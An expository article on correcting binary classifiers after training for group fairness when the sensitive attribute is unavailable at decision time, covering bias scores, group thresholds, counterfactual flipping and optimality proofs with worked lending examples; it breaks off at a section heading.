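# Correcting a classifier for fairness when the sensitive attribute is unknown at decision time

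## Group fairness, and when the sensitive attribute is missing

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to approve or refuse loan applicants, and employers use them to choose which candidates to interview. A learning algorithm usually derives the sorting rule from records of people whose outcomes are already known. The rule can be accurate overall and still approve one sex or racial group far more often than another, or make most of its mistakes to one group's disadvantage. Research on group fairness measures these differences and looks for ways to reduce them. The characteristic that separates the groups is called the sensitive attribute, written A.

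Withholding A from the classifier mostly fails as a remedy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that other inputs tend to carry the same information. A visit to Pinterest, to use their example, is only a weak clue to someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many weak clues that together predict it fairly reliably. A classifier trained without the attribute can therefore learn essentially the same rule as one trained with it. Reducing the difference between groups usually requires a deliberate correction, and most corrections use each person's group, which the organisation making the decision often does not know.

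### From a score to a decision

Let X be everything the classifier receives about a person, such as income and credit history. Let Y be the outcome the organisation wants to predict, with Y = 1 if the outcome is favourable (the applicant repays) and Y = 0 otherwise. Most classifiers reach their decision, Ŷ, by computing a score, which is higher when Y = 1 seems more likely, and then comparing that score with a threshold.

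The ideal score is the true probability P(Y=1|X), the fraction of positive outcomes among all people with exactly these inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the most accurate rule possible is:

Ŷ = 1 if P(Y=1|X) > 0.5, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

If an applicant will repay with probability p, approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − p and refusing them is a mistake with probability p, so approval is the better choice exactly when p is above one half. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier. The threshold moves when the two mistakes have unequal costs. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) consider a lender for whom a bad loan costs 82/18 times as much as a missed good one (about 4.6 times). That lender should approve only people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

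Nobody knows the true probabilities for real people, because too few people share any exact combination of inputs. A trained model estimates them, sometimes well. Barocas and colleagues report the conventional wisdom that certain standard models are close to Bayes-optimal on tables with many more rows than columns. The base classifier is the trained model before correction.

### Three gaps between groups

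Suppose a lender runs its base classifier on 100 applicants from each of two groups and later learns who would have repaid. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among these | 48 | 24 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 40 | 60 |
| Approved among these | 8 | 6 |
| Approved in total | 56 | 30 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates, whatever the outcomes:

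DP gap = |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)| = |0.56 − 0.30| = 0.26.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among only those who would repay. Their approval rate is the true positive rate:

EOp gap = |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1)| = |48/60 − 24/40| = 0.20.

The equalized odds gap also takes in the people who would default. Their approval rate is the false positive rate, here 8/40 = 0.20 in group 0 and 6/60 = 0.10 in group 1. The gap is the larger of the two differences:

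EO gap = max over y = 0, 1 of |P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=y)| = max(0.10, 0.20) = 0.20.

Organisations rarely require a gap of exactly zero. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate classifier whose gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance δ.

Researchers disagree about which gap to choose. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and choosing carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the table, a perfect classifier would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other, a parity gap of 0.20. Equalized odds and equal opportunity both allow a perfect classifier, but they also have problems. Barocas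 and colleagues point out that the recorded outcome Y may itself reflect past injustice, in which case equalizing error rates measured against it does little good. The most accurate predictor also generally has different error rates in different groups, so equalizing them can leave some group with worse predictions than it could have had.

A lender generally cannot equalize true positive rates, false positive rates and approval rates across groups all at once. Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. A group in which a fraction b would repay then has an approval rate of t·b + f·(1 − b), so the two groups' approval rates differ by (t − f)(b₀ − b₁). With t = 0.8, f = 0.2 and the repayment rates in the table, the difference is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The difference is zero only if the groups repay at equal rates or if t = f, which means the classifier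 approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

### Correcting before, during or after training

An organisation can correct a classifier for fairness at three points. Before training, it can reweight or transform the data to weaken the link between group and outcome. During training, it can add a fairness constraint to the learning algorithm's objective. After training, it can leave the model unchanged and alter some of its outputs, which is called post-hoc correction. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, note that correction before training requires access to the training data and correction during training requires access to the model as it trains, whereas most post-hoc methods work on the outputs of any model.

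Many organisations need post-processing because they cannot retrain the model they use, for example when they buy its scores from a supplier. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, mention this "model as a service" arrangement, along with tight computing budgets and training pipelines that nobody can modify. They also mention teams that discover a model needs correcting only after they have trained and evaluated it.

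Correcting a classifier's outputs after training can, in theory, work less well than correcting it during training. Xian and Zhao cite work by Woodworth and colleagues, who constructed problems where this happens because the available family of models is too limited to contain the ideal score. Xian and Zhao also cite a study by Cruz and Hardt on real data, in which correction after training gave the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Doing both does not obviously help. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes an experiment on two tabular datasets that applied a fairness constraint during training until the gap fell below a set level, then corrected the outputs. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone. Correction during training took more computing but could act on the model's internal representation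 of people, which adjusting the outputs does not change.

### A separate threshold for each group

The classic post-hoc correction comes from Hardt and colleagues. Keep the score R as it is, and replace the single threshold t with one threshold per group:

Ŷ = 1 if R > t_A.

To close the equal opportunity gap, the lender first calculates the true positive rate that each possible threshold would give in each group. For each target rate, it then finds the threshold that achieves that rate in each group, and it chooses the target that costs it least. In the table above, the lender might keep group 0's threshold at 0.50 and lower group 1's to, say, 0.45, where 32 of the 40 repayers in group 1 get loans and both true positive rates are 0.8.

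Equalized odds is harder, because the false positive rates must match as well. As the threshold moves, each group's true positive rate traces a curve against its false positive rate, and the groups' curves may not meet at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by allowing a group to have two thresholds. The lender refuses applicants below the lower one, approves those above the upper one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability. This randomisation lets the lender reach points underneath a curve as well as on it, so it can find a pair of rates attainable in every group. However, no group's rates can then be better than those attainable for the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst.

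Their case study estimated that price using a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. For the lender with the 82% cut-off, one common threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures depend on the lender's assumed costs and on counting a default on any account as a bad outcome, so the ordering is more instructive than the percentages.

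There is a strong argument for this approach despite its drawback. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is Bayes-optimal, the right group thresholds (randomised where necessary) give the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds, so retraining cannot improve on it. The same holds for equal opportunity. With an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the largest difference between the distributions of the imperfect and the ideal score within any combination of group and outcome.

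The method uses the sensitive attribute twice, first to choose the thresholds and then to apply them. To choose them, the lender needs only aggregate statistics that give the joint distribution of score, group and outcome. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a lender could even compute these under a formal privacy guarantee. To apply the thresholds, the lender must know each applicant's group, because the threshold t_A depends on it. For example, an applicant who scores 0.47 gets a loan if she belongs to group 1 but is refused if she belongs to group 0.

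*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) states that the postprocessing method assumes the true attribute is available for every data point. Chen and colleagues call this assumption impractical when privacy protection makes the attribute unavailable at decision time. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) still describes most fairness methods as requiring access to sensitive attributes, either to define the criterion or to carry out the correction.

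### What the organisation knows, and when

Group thresholds work as designed when an organisation knows the attribute, both in its old records and for each new person, and may act on it. Some organisations are in this position. In medicine, Barocas and colleagues note, the right medication sometimes legitimately depends on race where race correlates with an underlying cause. In US lending, a lender may ask about a protected characteristic to establish eligibility for a special purpose credit program, though the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that a rule in force since July 2026 practically ends these programs at for-profit lenders.

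Others have the attribute in the data on which they train and validate a model, but not at decision time. Bias scores address this situation, and US mortgage lending comes close to it. *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, requires a lender to ask anyone applying for a mortgage on their main home about ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, so that regulators can check for discrimination. Applicants may decline, and the lender must then record ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from appearance or surname, so some of the labels on file are guesses. Yet the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) forbids a creditor to consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law provides otherwise. The lender therefore has the information but may not consider it when deciding. Whether it may use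 the information to build a correction is a further legal question. Separate record-keeping can produce the same pattern. The race labels in the credit-score data above came from the Social Security Administration, and a lender has no such records for a new applicant.

An organisation may also know the attribute for only a small sample of people. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) gives the example of a credit card company whose form makes demographic questions optional, so only a few customers answer them. A creditor can also collect such a sample under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, which allows it to ask about race or sex for a self-test of its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not reply. People who answer may well differ from people who don't, so the sample can be unrepresentative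 as well as small.

Finally, an organisation may never know the attribute for anyone, either because it didn't ask or because the law forbade asking. The CFPB rule, for example, bars creditors from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from exceptions such as mortgages and self-tests. Without labels, the organisation cannot directly measure any of the three gaps, let alone close one. According to Kenfack and colleagues, methods for this case are designed instead to improve results for whichever unidentified group fares worst.

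An "attribute-blind" system makes decisions without group labels, but developing it still requires them. A bias score compares how much reversing a person's decision would shrink the gap with how much it would reduce accuracy. The effect on the gap depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group, and estimating that likelihood requires an attribute predictor trained on people whose group is recorded. Developers also need people with recorded groups to check how much a given set of reversals actually reduces the gap, and whether it is then within the tolerance δ.

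Equal opportunity and equalized odds require the predictor to estimate more, because they compare groups defined by outcome as well as by the sensitive attribute. Xian and Zhao observe that their framework must then learn to predict membership in these groups even if the system receives A, since nobody knows Y at decision time. An organisation with only a small labelled sample can still do this, with rougher estimates. One with no labels would have to use labelled data from another dataset and assume that the people in it resemble its own applicants.

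## What a bias score measures

Once a lender has a trained classifier and an attribute predictor, it corrects the classifier by choosing which decisions to reverse. Chen and colleagues' bias score ranks the candidates for reversal, and its formula is simplest for demographic parity.

### The cost of a reversal

Suppose the base decision about an applicant is right with probability p. The opposite decision is then right with probability 1 − p, so reversing the decision costs, in expectation,

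η = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

of a correct decision. This quantity is the classifier's confidence. If an applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, the lender approves and η is 0.10. Refusing 100 such people would turn away 55 who would repay and avoid 45 defaults, a net loss of ten correct decisions. If the applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, η is 0.80 and the same change would lose eighty.

Refusals work the same way. A lender that refuses someone with a 45% chance of repaying is right with probability 0.55, so η is again 0.10. η is never negative, because the base classifier always picks the more likely outcome. The total loss of accuracy is the sum of η over everyone whose decision the lender reverses, divided by the number of applicants. This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

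### The effect on the gap

The signed parity gap is group 0's approval rate minus group 1's, so a positive gap means group 0 has the higher approval rate.

If the lender knew everyone's group, the arithmetic would be easy. Approving one more member of group 0 raises that group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group, which widens a positive gap. Approving one more member of group 1 narrows it. Since the lender doesn't know the group, it has to weight the two possibilities by their probabilities. Write r₀ for p(A=0|X)/Pr(A=0), which is how many times likelier than the average applicant this person is to belong to group 0, and r₁ for the same ratio in group 1. Among n applicants, group 0 has n·Pr(A=0) members, so approving the person raises group 0's approval rate by r₀/n on average, and group 1's by r₁/n. The signed gap therefore grows by (r₀ − r₁)/n. The n is the same for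 everybody, so it can go. Reversing an approval removes the person's contribution, and reversing a refusal adds it. The factor 2Ŷ − 1, which is +1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal, takes care of the difference:

f = (2Ŷ − 1)(r₀ − r₁).

A positive f means that the reversal reduces group 0's lead.

Dividing by Pr(A=0) and Pr(A=1), which add up to one, makes r₀ − r₁ positive exactly when p(A=0|X) is larger than Pr(A=0), that is, when the applicant is more likely than the average applicant to belong to group 0. A probability above 50% isn't enough. Suppose 90% of applicants are in group 0, and the attribute predictor gives one approved woman a 70% chance of being in it. She is probably in group 0, but she is also three times as likely as the average applicant to be in group 1, and because that group is small, each member has a larger effect on its approval rate. Her r₀ − r₁ is 0.7/0.9 − 0.3/0.1,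 or about −2.2, so refusing her would, in expectation, increase group 0's lead in approval rate.

### The ratio, and what happens near the boundary

The bias score divides the effect by the cost:

s = f/η.

A score of 12 means that the reversal takes 12 percentage points off group 0's lead for every percentage point of accuracy lost. If group 0 is ahead, the lender first reverses the decisions with the highest scores. If group 1 is ahead, it starts with the most negative scores, and the threshold that a score must pass is negative too. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing reversals in this order loses the least accuracy for a given gap.

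At the decision boundary, where repayment and default are equally likely, η is zero. But f need not be zero there, so scores can grow without limit near the boundary. A refused applicant with f = 1.2 has a score of 12 if her chance of repaying is 45%, 60 if it is 49%, and 600 if it is 49.9%. At 51% the lender approves her, the factor 2Ŷ − 1 changes sign, and her score jumps to −60.

That makes little difference to her, although it looks alarming. If group 0 is ahead and the threshold is, say, 10, she gets the loan either way, because the correction turns her refusal into an approval at 49% and leaves her approval alone at 51%.

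A large score can also go with a tiny effect. Suppose two groups are the same size, and an approved applicant has a 50.1% chance of repaying and a 51% chance of being in group 0. The attribute predictor gives the lender almost no information about his group. His f is 0.04 and his η is 0.002, so his score is 20. Refusing him would barely change the gap and barely reduce accuracy.

### Five types of applicant

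Here is an invented case with two groups of equal size and five equally common types of applicant.

| Type | Chance of repaying | Chance of being in group 0 | Base decision | η | f | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.80 | Approve | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.70 | Approve | 0.20 | 0.8 | 4 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.30 | Approve | 0.10 | −0.8 | −8 |
| d | 0.45 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.10 | 1.2 | 12 |
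| e | 0.10 | 0.50 | Refuse | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 applicants, there are 200 of each type and 500 people in each group. The lender approves types a, b and c, which comes to 360 people in group 0 and 240 in group 1. The approval rates are 0.72 and 0.48, so the gap is 0.24. The lender decides correctly for 700 people, an accuracy of 0.70.

Type d has the highest score. If the lender approves all 200 applicants of this type, it adds 40 people from group 0 and 160 from group 1. Both groups then have 400 approvals out of 500, so there is no gap. Of the 200 new borrowers, 90 repay and 110 default, so the lender makes 20 fewer correct decisions and its accuracy falls by 0.02.

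Refusing type a would also close the gap, since f is the same. That removes 160 approvals from group 0 and 40 from group 1, which leaves both groups at 200 out of 500. Of the 200 people refused, 180 would have repaid, so the lender makes 160 fewer correct decisions overall. Accuracy falls by 0.16, eight times the drop from approving type d.

The other reversals are even worse or close only part of the gap. Refusing type b incurs a loss of 0.04 and leaves a gap of 0.08. Refusing type c incurs a loss of 0.02 and widens the gap to 0.40, because most of its members belong to the group that is already behind. Approving type e incurs a loss of 0.16 and does not improve parity.

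### Scores for the other two gaps

For equal opportunity only people who would repay count, so the score replaces each group with its repayers. It keeps the form

s = (2Ŷ − 1)(r₀ − r₁)/η,

but r₀ is now p(A=0, Y=1|X)/Pr(A=0, Y=1): the chance that this applicant is a repayer in group 0, divided by the share of such repayers among all applicants. The ratio r₁ changes in the same way.

If both groups are equally likely to repay within each type, the scores for types a to e are about 2.1, 3.4, −11, 12.5 and 0.05. Type d still has the highest score, and approving it cuts the difference in true positive rates from 0.26 to 0.01.

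Equalized odds adds a second score, with Y=0 in place of Y=1, for the difference in false positive rates. In the example, group 0's false positive rate starts 0.13 higher than group 1's. Approving type d nearly closes the gap in true positive rates but leaves group 1's false positive rate 0.09 higher than group 0's, so the lender has to weigh both scores for every applicant.

Chen and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment on 1,200 artificial data points. When they tightened the tolerance from 0.15 to 0.01, the best correction no longer reversed some of the decisions it had reversed before. They conclude that under equalized odds no single score can measure how fair a decision is.

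### Is it a measure of bias?

For demographic parity, Chen and colleagues think a single score, s, can measure the bias of an individual decision. Their example is two students admitted to a university who are equally likely to come from the advantaged group, one with a strong academic record and one borderline. They argue that admitting the strong student is fairer, and the borderline student gets the higher bias score. (Their text gives the strong student the lower η, which must be a slip, since by their own definition a strong record means high confidence.) They also cite work by Bhattacharya and colleagues showing that when universities narrow a gender gap, borderline applicants typically lose out.

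This is a reasonable account of whom to reconsider first, but a poor one of who has suffered bias. The lender in the example refuses type d because 55% of them would default, and it would refuse anyone else with the same risk, in either group. The score of 12 doesn't indicate any error or prejudice in that decision. Of the 200 people with this score, 40 belong to group 0, the group with the higher approval rate. The formula also doesn't include the overall gap in approval rates, so type d would still score 12 even if the decisions about everyone else made the two groups' overall rates equal.

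The bias score s reflects more than each decision's share of the group gap, which would be a fair description of f. Types a and d have the same f but score 1.5 and 12. The whole difference comes from η, which depends only on how sure the classifier is about repayment.

Someone the model has treated very badly can get a low score. For example, an applicant may be certain to repay, while a model trained on distorted records gives her a 20% chance. If she has an 80% chance of belonging to group 1, her f is 1.2, the same as type d's. But the model's wrong prediction is a confident one, so η is 0.6 and her score is only 2. The correction would reach her long after type d, and after type b too.

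A positive score can also lead to someone being refused a loan. Type b applicants score 4 because refusing them would help to even up the approval rates, although 60% of them would have repaid. The score s measures how much reversing a decision would help meet a target for the groups, relative to the accuracy lost.

### Flipping the attribute instead

Two other methods are closer to the everyday idea of bias against a person. They are based on what the model would have output for the same applicant if the form had listed the other group.

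The first comes from Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*. Their individual bias score is

b = ŷ_S(x, 1) − ŷ_S(x, 0),

where ŷ_S is the model's score, x stands for the ordinary inputs, and 1 and 0 stand for the privileged and unprivileged groups. If a model gives a woman a score of 0.44 and would give a man with identical inputs 0.56, her b is 0.12.

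To build the correction, Lohia and colleagues compute b for the unprivileged people in a validation set and mark those with the highest values. They set the cut-off so that the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions is between 0.8 and 1.25. They then train a second, small model to recognise the marked people from their ordinary inputs. At decision time the system runs this detector on each new member of the unprivileged group, and anyone it flags gets the decision the original model would make if their group were entered as privileged. Everybody else keeps the original decision. Computing b for each new person instead would take extra queries, and Lohia and colleagues have in mind companies that pay for every query.

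The correction reduced both individual bias and the disparity between groups on all six tasks tested, which came from three standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending. Accuracy stayed close to the original. A competing method that favours the unprivileged group whenever the model's prediction is uncertain reduced group disparity more on five of the six tasks, but it sometimes made individual bias worse.

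A follow-up, *Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, 2021), explicitly treats the size of the change when the attribute is flipped as a measure of injustice. It calls this size the "Unfairness Quotient" and corrects the people with the largest values first. On a dataset of criminal sentences, reaching the fairness target took 784 changed outcomes in this order and 1,163 in random order. Bias scores can produce a very different order, because they put first the reversals that lose the least accuracy for the fairness gained, regardless of how unjustly the person was treated.

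The second method needs less information at decision time. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, short for Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions, run the model once with each group entered and take the average:

½ [ŷ_S(x, 0) + ŷ_S(x, 1)].

The woman in the example gets 0.50, and so does the man. Nobody needs to know which of the two queries used the person's real group. The methods therefore ask for quite different things:

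| Does the correction need… | Bias score | Individual bias score | Counterfactual averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person's true group at decision time? | No | Yes | No |
| a model that takes the group as an input? | No | Yes | Yes |
| an attribute predictor? | Yes | No | No |
| recorded outcomes to set it up? | Yes | No | No |

The second row is the serious obstacle for anyone who cannot use the attribute. Many lenders never gave it to their model, so there is nothing to flip. Others cannot query the model at all. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) adapted the method of Lohia and colleagues for a college in that position, but had to flip the attribute in their own surrogate model.

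Flipping the sensitive attribute also misses any influence it has through other inputs. *FlipTest* (2019) uses the example of a hiring model that receives only hair length and work experience. Gender isn't an input, so nobody can flip it. Even if it were, flipping it would leave hair length, a clue to gender, unchanged. *FlipTest* instead matches each woman with a similar man, choosing the pairs to minimize the total distance between partners.

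In the example with five types of applicant, the lender's classifier doesn't receive the group as an input, so every applicant has an individual bias score of zero. Averaging two identical outputs changes nothing, and the parity gap stays at 0.24.

Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that they guarantee parity only if the ordinary inputs are statistically independent of the group, which is rarely true in real data. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, averaging cut the gap between the sexes from 0.187 to 0.116 for a logistic regression and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. For a random forest, the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

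The logistic regression result is a little odd because the gap after averaging is well below both the gap with the right sex and the gap with the wrong sex for everyone (0.178). If the gap were measured in average scores, averaging would put it exactly halfway between those two. The lower figure must therefore come from where the scores fall around the decision threshold, so it may not carry over to other data.

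Arévalo and Oliva also state a theorem that, after averaging, the equalized odds gap is at most half the average change in output from flipping the attribute. This cannot be true in general. Flipping the attribute doesn't change the five-type classifier's output, so the theorem implies a gap of zero, but the true positive rates differ by 0.26. Their proof starts by comparing the scores of two groups of people but ends by comparing two scores for the same person.

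## Why a simple rule on bias scores is optimal

Chen and colleagues prove that, if the lender knows the true probabilities, no method of choosing which decisions to reverse can do better than a cut-off on bias scores. This includes reversing the decisions with the largest effect on the gap, reversing the ones the classifier is least sure about, or following a complex rule that uses everything on the application form.

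Their Theorem 1 allows for several gaps at once. Each gap k has its own effect f_k, and therefore its own bias score s_k = f_k/η. Among all classifiers that keep every gap within the tolerance δ, the most accurate one reverses a base decision exactly when

z₁s₁ + z₂s₂ + … > 1.

The weights z are the same for every applicant. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each involve one gap, so the sum has a single term, and with t = 1/z the rule becomes s/t > 1. As before, the threshold t is positive if group 0 is ahead and negative if group 1 is. If the gap is already within δ, z is zero and the classifier's predictions stay the same.

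### The proof for demographic parity

The argument comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests. To catch as many real cases as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms, a test should flag the observations with the highest ratio of "probability if real" to "probability if false". Any other choice leaves out an observation with a higher ratio than one it includes, so swapping the two improves the test. Here f and η take the place of the two probabilities.

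Suppose group 0's approval rate is ahead by G, where G > δ. The lender must reduce that lead by at least R = G − δ. Let κ(X) be the chance that a plan reverses the decision about an applicant with inputs X, and let E be the average over all applicants. The plan then reduces the lead by E[fκ] and accuracy by E[ηκ].

Let κ be the plan that reverses every decision with s > t, with t chosen so that E[fκ] = R. Such a positive t always exists if the scores vary continuously. As the lender lowers t from a very high value towards zero, the amount of the lead removed grows continuously from zero. At t = 0, the plan reverses every decision whose reversal reduces group 0's lead, which is enough to eliminate the lead.

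Now let κ′ be any other plan that meets the tolerance, so that E[fκ′] is at least R. For every single applicant,

(κ − κ′)(f − tη) ≥ 0.

If s > t, then f − tη is positive, and κ is 1, so κ − κ′ cannot be negative. If s ≤ t, then f − tη is zero or negative, and κ is 0, so κ − κ′ is zero or negative too. Averaging over all applicants and rearranging gives

E[fκ] − E[fκ′] ≥ t(E[ηκ] − E[ηκ′]).

The left side is R minus something at least as large as R, so it is zero or negative. Since t is positive, the bracket on the right must be zero or negative as well. The cut-off plan therefore loses no more accuracy than κ′. (Chen and colleagues run the argument the other way round: they hold accuracy fixed and show that no other plan narrows the gap further.)

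The proof also shows that t is roughly how many points of gap each of the last few reversals removes per point of accuracy lost. With t = 10, tightening the tolerance by one more percentage point would therefore lower accuracy by about a tenth of a point. A stricter tolerance needs a lower t, so each further point of tightening lowers accuracy by more.

### Several gaps at once

With two gaps, there is no longer a single order in which to reverse decisions, because someone can have a high score for one gap and a low score for the other. Chen and colleagues therefore use linear programming. The lender chooses a number κ between 0 and 1 for each applicant to minimize E[ηκ] while keeping each gap between −δ and δ. This is a linear program because E[ηκ] and both gaps are linear in κ.

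Linear programming duality lets the lender replace the limits on the gaps with a reward of z_k for each unit it removes from gap k. The lender can then decide on each applicant separately. Reversing a decision loses η and gains z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, so it is worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds η. Dividing by η gives the rule in the theorem.

The remaining step is to show that some set of penalty weights leads to a plan that respects every limit and loses as little accuracy as possible. For a finite number of applicant types, this is a standard theorem. Chen and colleagues extend it to continuous inputs by dividing applicants into finitely many cells, applying the theorem, and making the cells ever smaller.

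The theorem's weights come from the Lagrange multipliers on the gap limits. A weight can be negative because each gap has a limit on both sides, and the lender may need to reduce either group's lead. Approving everybody closes every gap, so as long as δ is above zero, there is always a plan that satisfies all the limits with room to spare. This keeps the multipliers finite, which is why the theorem requires a positive δ.

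*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) uses a generalized version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma instead. According to Chen and colleagues, that lemma needs weights under which the best plan exactly reaches every limit. Duality doesn't need this, because if closing one gap brings another well inside its limit, the second gap gets a weight of zero.

### A threshold for each person

For demographic parity, the rule has a second form that is easier to picture. Write q for the applicant's chance of repaying, P(Y=1|X), and d(X) for r₀ − r₁, the contrast between the groups in the bias score. (Each r is the person's chance of being in that group, divided by the group's share of all applicants.)

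Suppose t is positive. If the lender's base decision is to approve, then η = 2q − 1 and f = d, so it reverses the approval when d > t(2q − 1), which means when q < 1/2 + d/(2t). If the base decision is to refuse, then η = 1 − 2q and f = −d, and it reverses the refusal when q > 1/2 + d/(2t). Both cases come to the same thing. The corrected classifier approves when

q > 1/2 + d(X)/(2t).

A negative t gives the same formula. So the correction moves the 50% threshold by an amount that depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. With two groups of equal size and t = 10, the threshold is 0.40 plus 0.20 times the chance of being in group 0. Someone with a 20% chance of being in group 0 needs a 44% chance of repaying, and someone with an 80% chance needs 56%. Written this way, the rule has no discontinuity at the decision boundary.

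Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the same rule in the form 2q − 1 > λd, where λ = 1/t. They criticize Chen and colleagues for not saying what λ is, and give it as the number that minimizes E[(2q − 1 − λd)₊] + δ|λ|, where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The criticism is a little harsh, because a lemma in Chen and colleagues' appendix includes a similar minimization for the weights, although their algorithm instead finds t by trying values on labelled data.

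Now suppose the inputs reveal A completely. The chance of being in group 0 is then either 0 or 1, and only two thresholds are left:

- 1/2 + 1/(2t·Pr(A=0)) for group 0
- 1/2 − 1/(2t·Pr(A=1)) for group 1.

With equal groups and t = 10, these are 0.60 and 0.40. This is the familiar correction with one threshold per group, and *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) gives a shift of the same size for a classifier that receives A. When the inputs don't reveal A, the personal threshold is an average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each group. Xian and Zhao write the threshold this way and call it "dynamic".

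Equal opportunity works similarly, but the correction multiplies q instead of adding to the threshold, because this criterion compares only repayers. Chen and colleagues show that if X reveals A, the threshold for group a is 1/2 + c_a/(4t − 2c_a), where c₀ = 1/Pr(A=0, Y=1) and c₁ = −1/Pr(A=1, Y=1). If 30% of all applicants are repayers in group 0 and 20% are repayers in group 1, t = 20 gives thresholds of about 0.55 for group 0 and 0.44 for group 1.

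Much of this is older than bias scores. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, the preprint of a 2018 conference paper, had already found the best classifier for demographic parity and for equal opportunity. In their set-up the lender minimizes the cost of its mistakes minus λ times a measure of fairness. For parity, the optimum is to approve when

P(Y=1|X) > c + λ(P(A=0|X) − c̄),

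where c and c̄ are constants that depend on the costs and on the fairness measure. Since d(X) equals P(A=0|X) − Pr(A=0), divided by the product of the two group shares, setting c = 1/2 and c̄ = Pr(A=0) gives exactly the personal threshold above.

Menon and Williamson also suggested training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining them. Changing λ requires no retraining. They tried this on a German credit dataset, with age above or below 25 as the sensitive attribute, and it was generally competitive with a method that imposes fairness during training. Xian and Zhao list this algorithm among those that need the attribute at decision time. That seems wrong, since Menon and Williamson's main result doesn't assume that the classifier receives A, and they treat that situation as a special case.

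Chen and colleagues extend the approach to several gaps, which covers equalized odds and lets a lender protect, say, sex and race together. They also replace the somewhat abstract λ with an explicit tolerance and a score for each decision.

### Equalized odds

Equalized odds needs two scores, s₀ for the gap in false positive rates and s₁ for the gap in true positive rates. If we plot each applicant at the point (s₀, s₁), the lender reverses the decisions on one side of a straight line, where z₀s₀ + z₁s₁ > 1.

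For demographic parity, tightening the tolerance only lowers the cut-off, so the lender still reverses every decision it reversed before, along with some others. When the rule is a line in the plane, tightening the tolerance can also turn the line, which puts some people back on the other side. This is how Chen and colleagues' artificial data could contain decisions that the best correction reverses at δ = 0.15 and restores at δ = 0.01.

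Such conflicts are likely in their data, where 500 of the 600 people with a positive outcome are in group 0 and 500 of the 600 with a negative outcome are in group 1. A refused applicant from this population might have a 45% chance of repaying and be equally likely to be in either group whatever the outcome. Approving her raises group 1's true positive rate more than group 0's, because group 1 has few repayers and each one has a larger effect on the rate. But it also raises group 0's false positive rate more than group 1's, because group 0 has few people who don't repay. Her scores are s₁ = 21.6 and s₀ = −26.4.

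Suppose group 0 is ahead on both rates, and at a loose tolerance only the true positive gap needs fixing, with weights z₁ = 0.06 and z₀ = 0. The sum is about 1.3, so she gets the loan. At a stricter tolerance the false positive gap starts to matter too, and the weights become, say, 0.07 and 0.02. Her sum drops to 0.98 and the lender refuses her again. (The weights are invented.)

Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, argue that each person's decision should move in only one direction as the tolerance changes, a property they call slack-consistency. Otherwise, a correction meant to help a disadvantaged group may deny a loan to a member who would have got one without it. They found violations with both fair training and group thresholds on standard datasets about income, crime and reoffending. They also proved that group thresholds are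 slack-consistent for demographic parity and equal opportunity if the score is the true probability given the inputs and the group, and if the lender may randomize.

When fairness is measured by a single gap and the scores are exact and untied, the bias-score rule is also consistent, even without the sensitive attribute, because lowering the cut-off never excludes anyone. The rule is not guaranteed to be consistent under equalized odds.

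### Exact probabilities and tied scores

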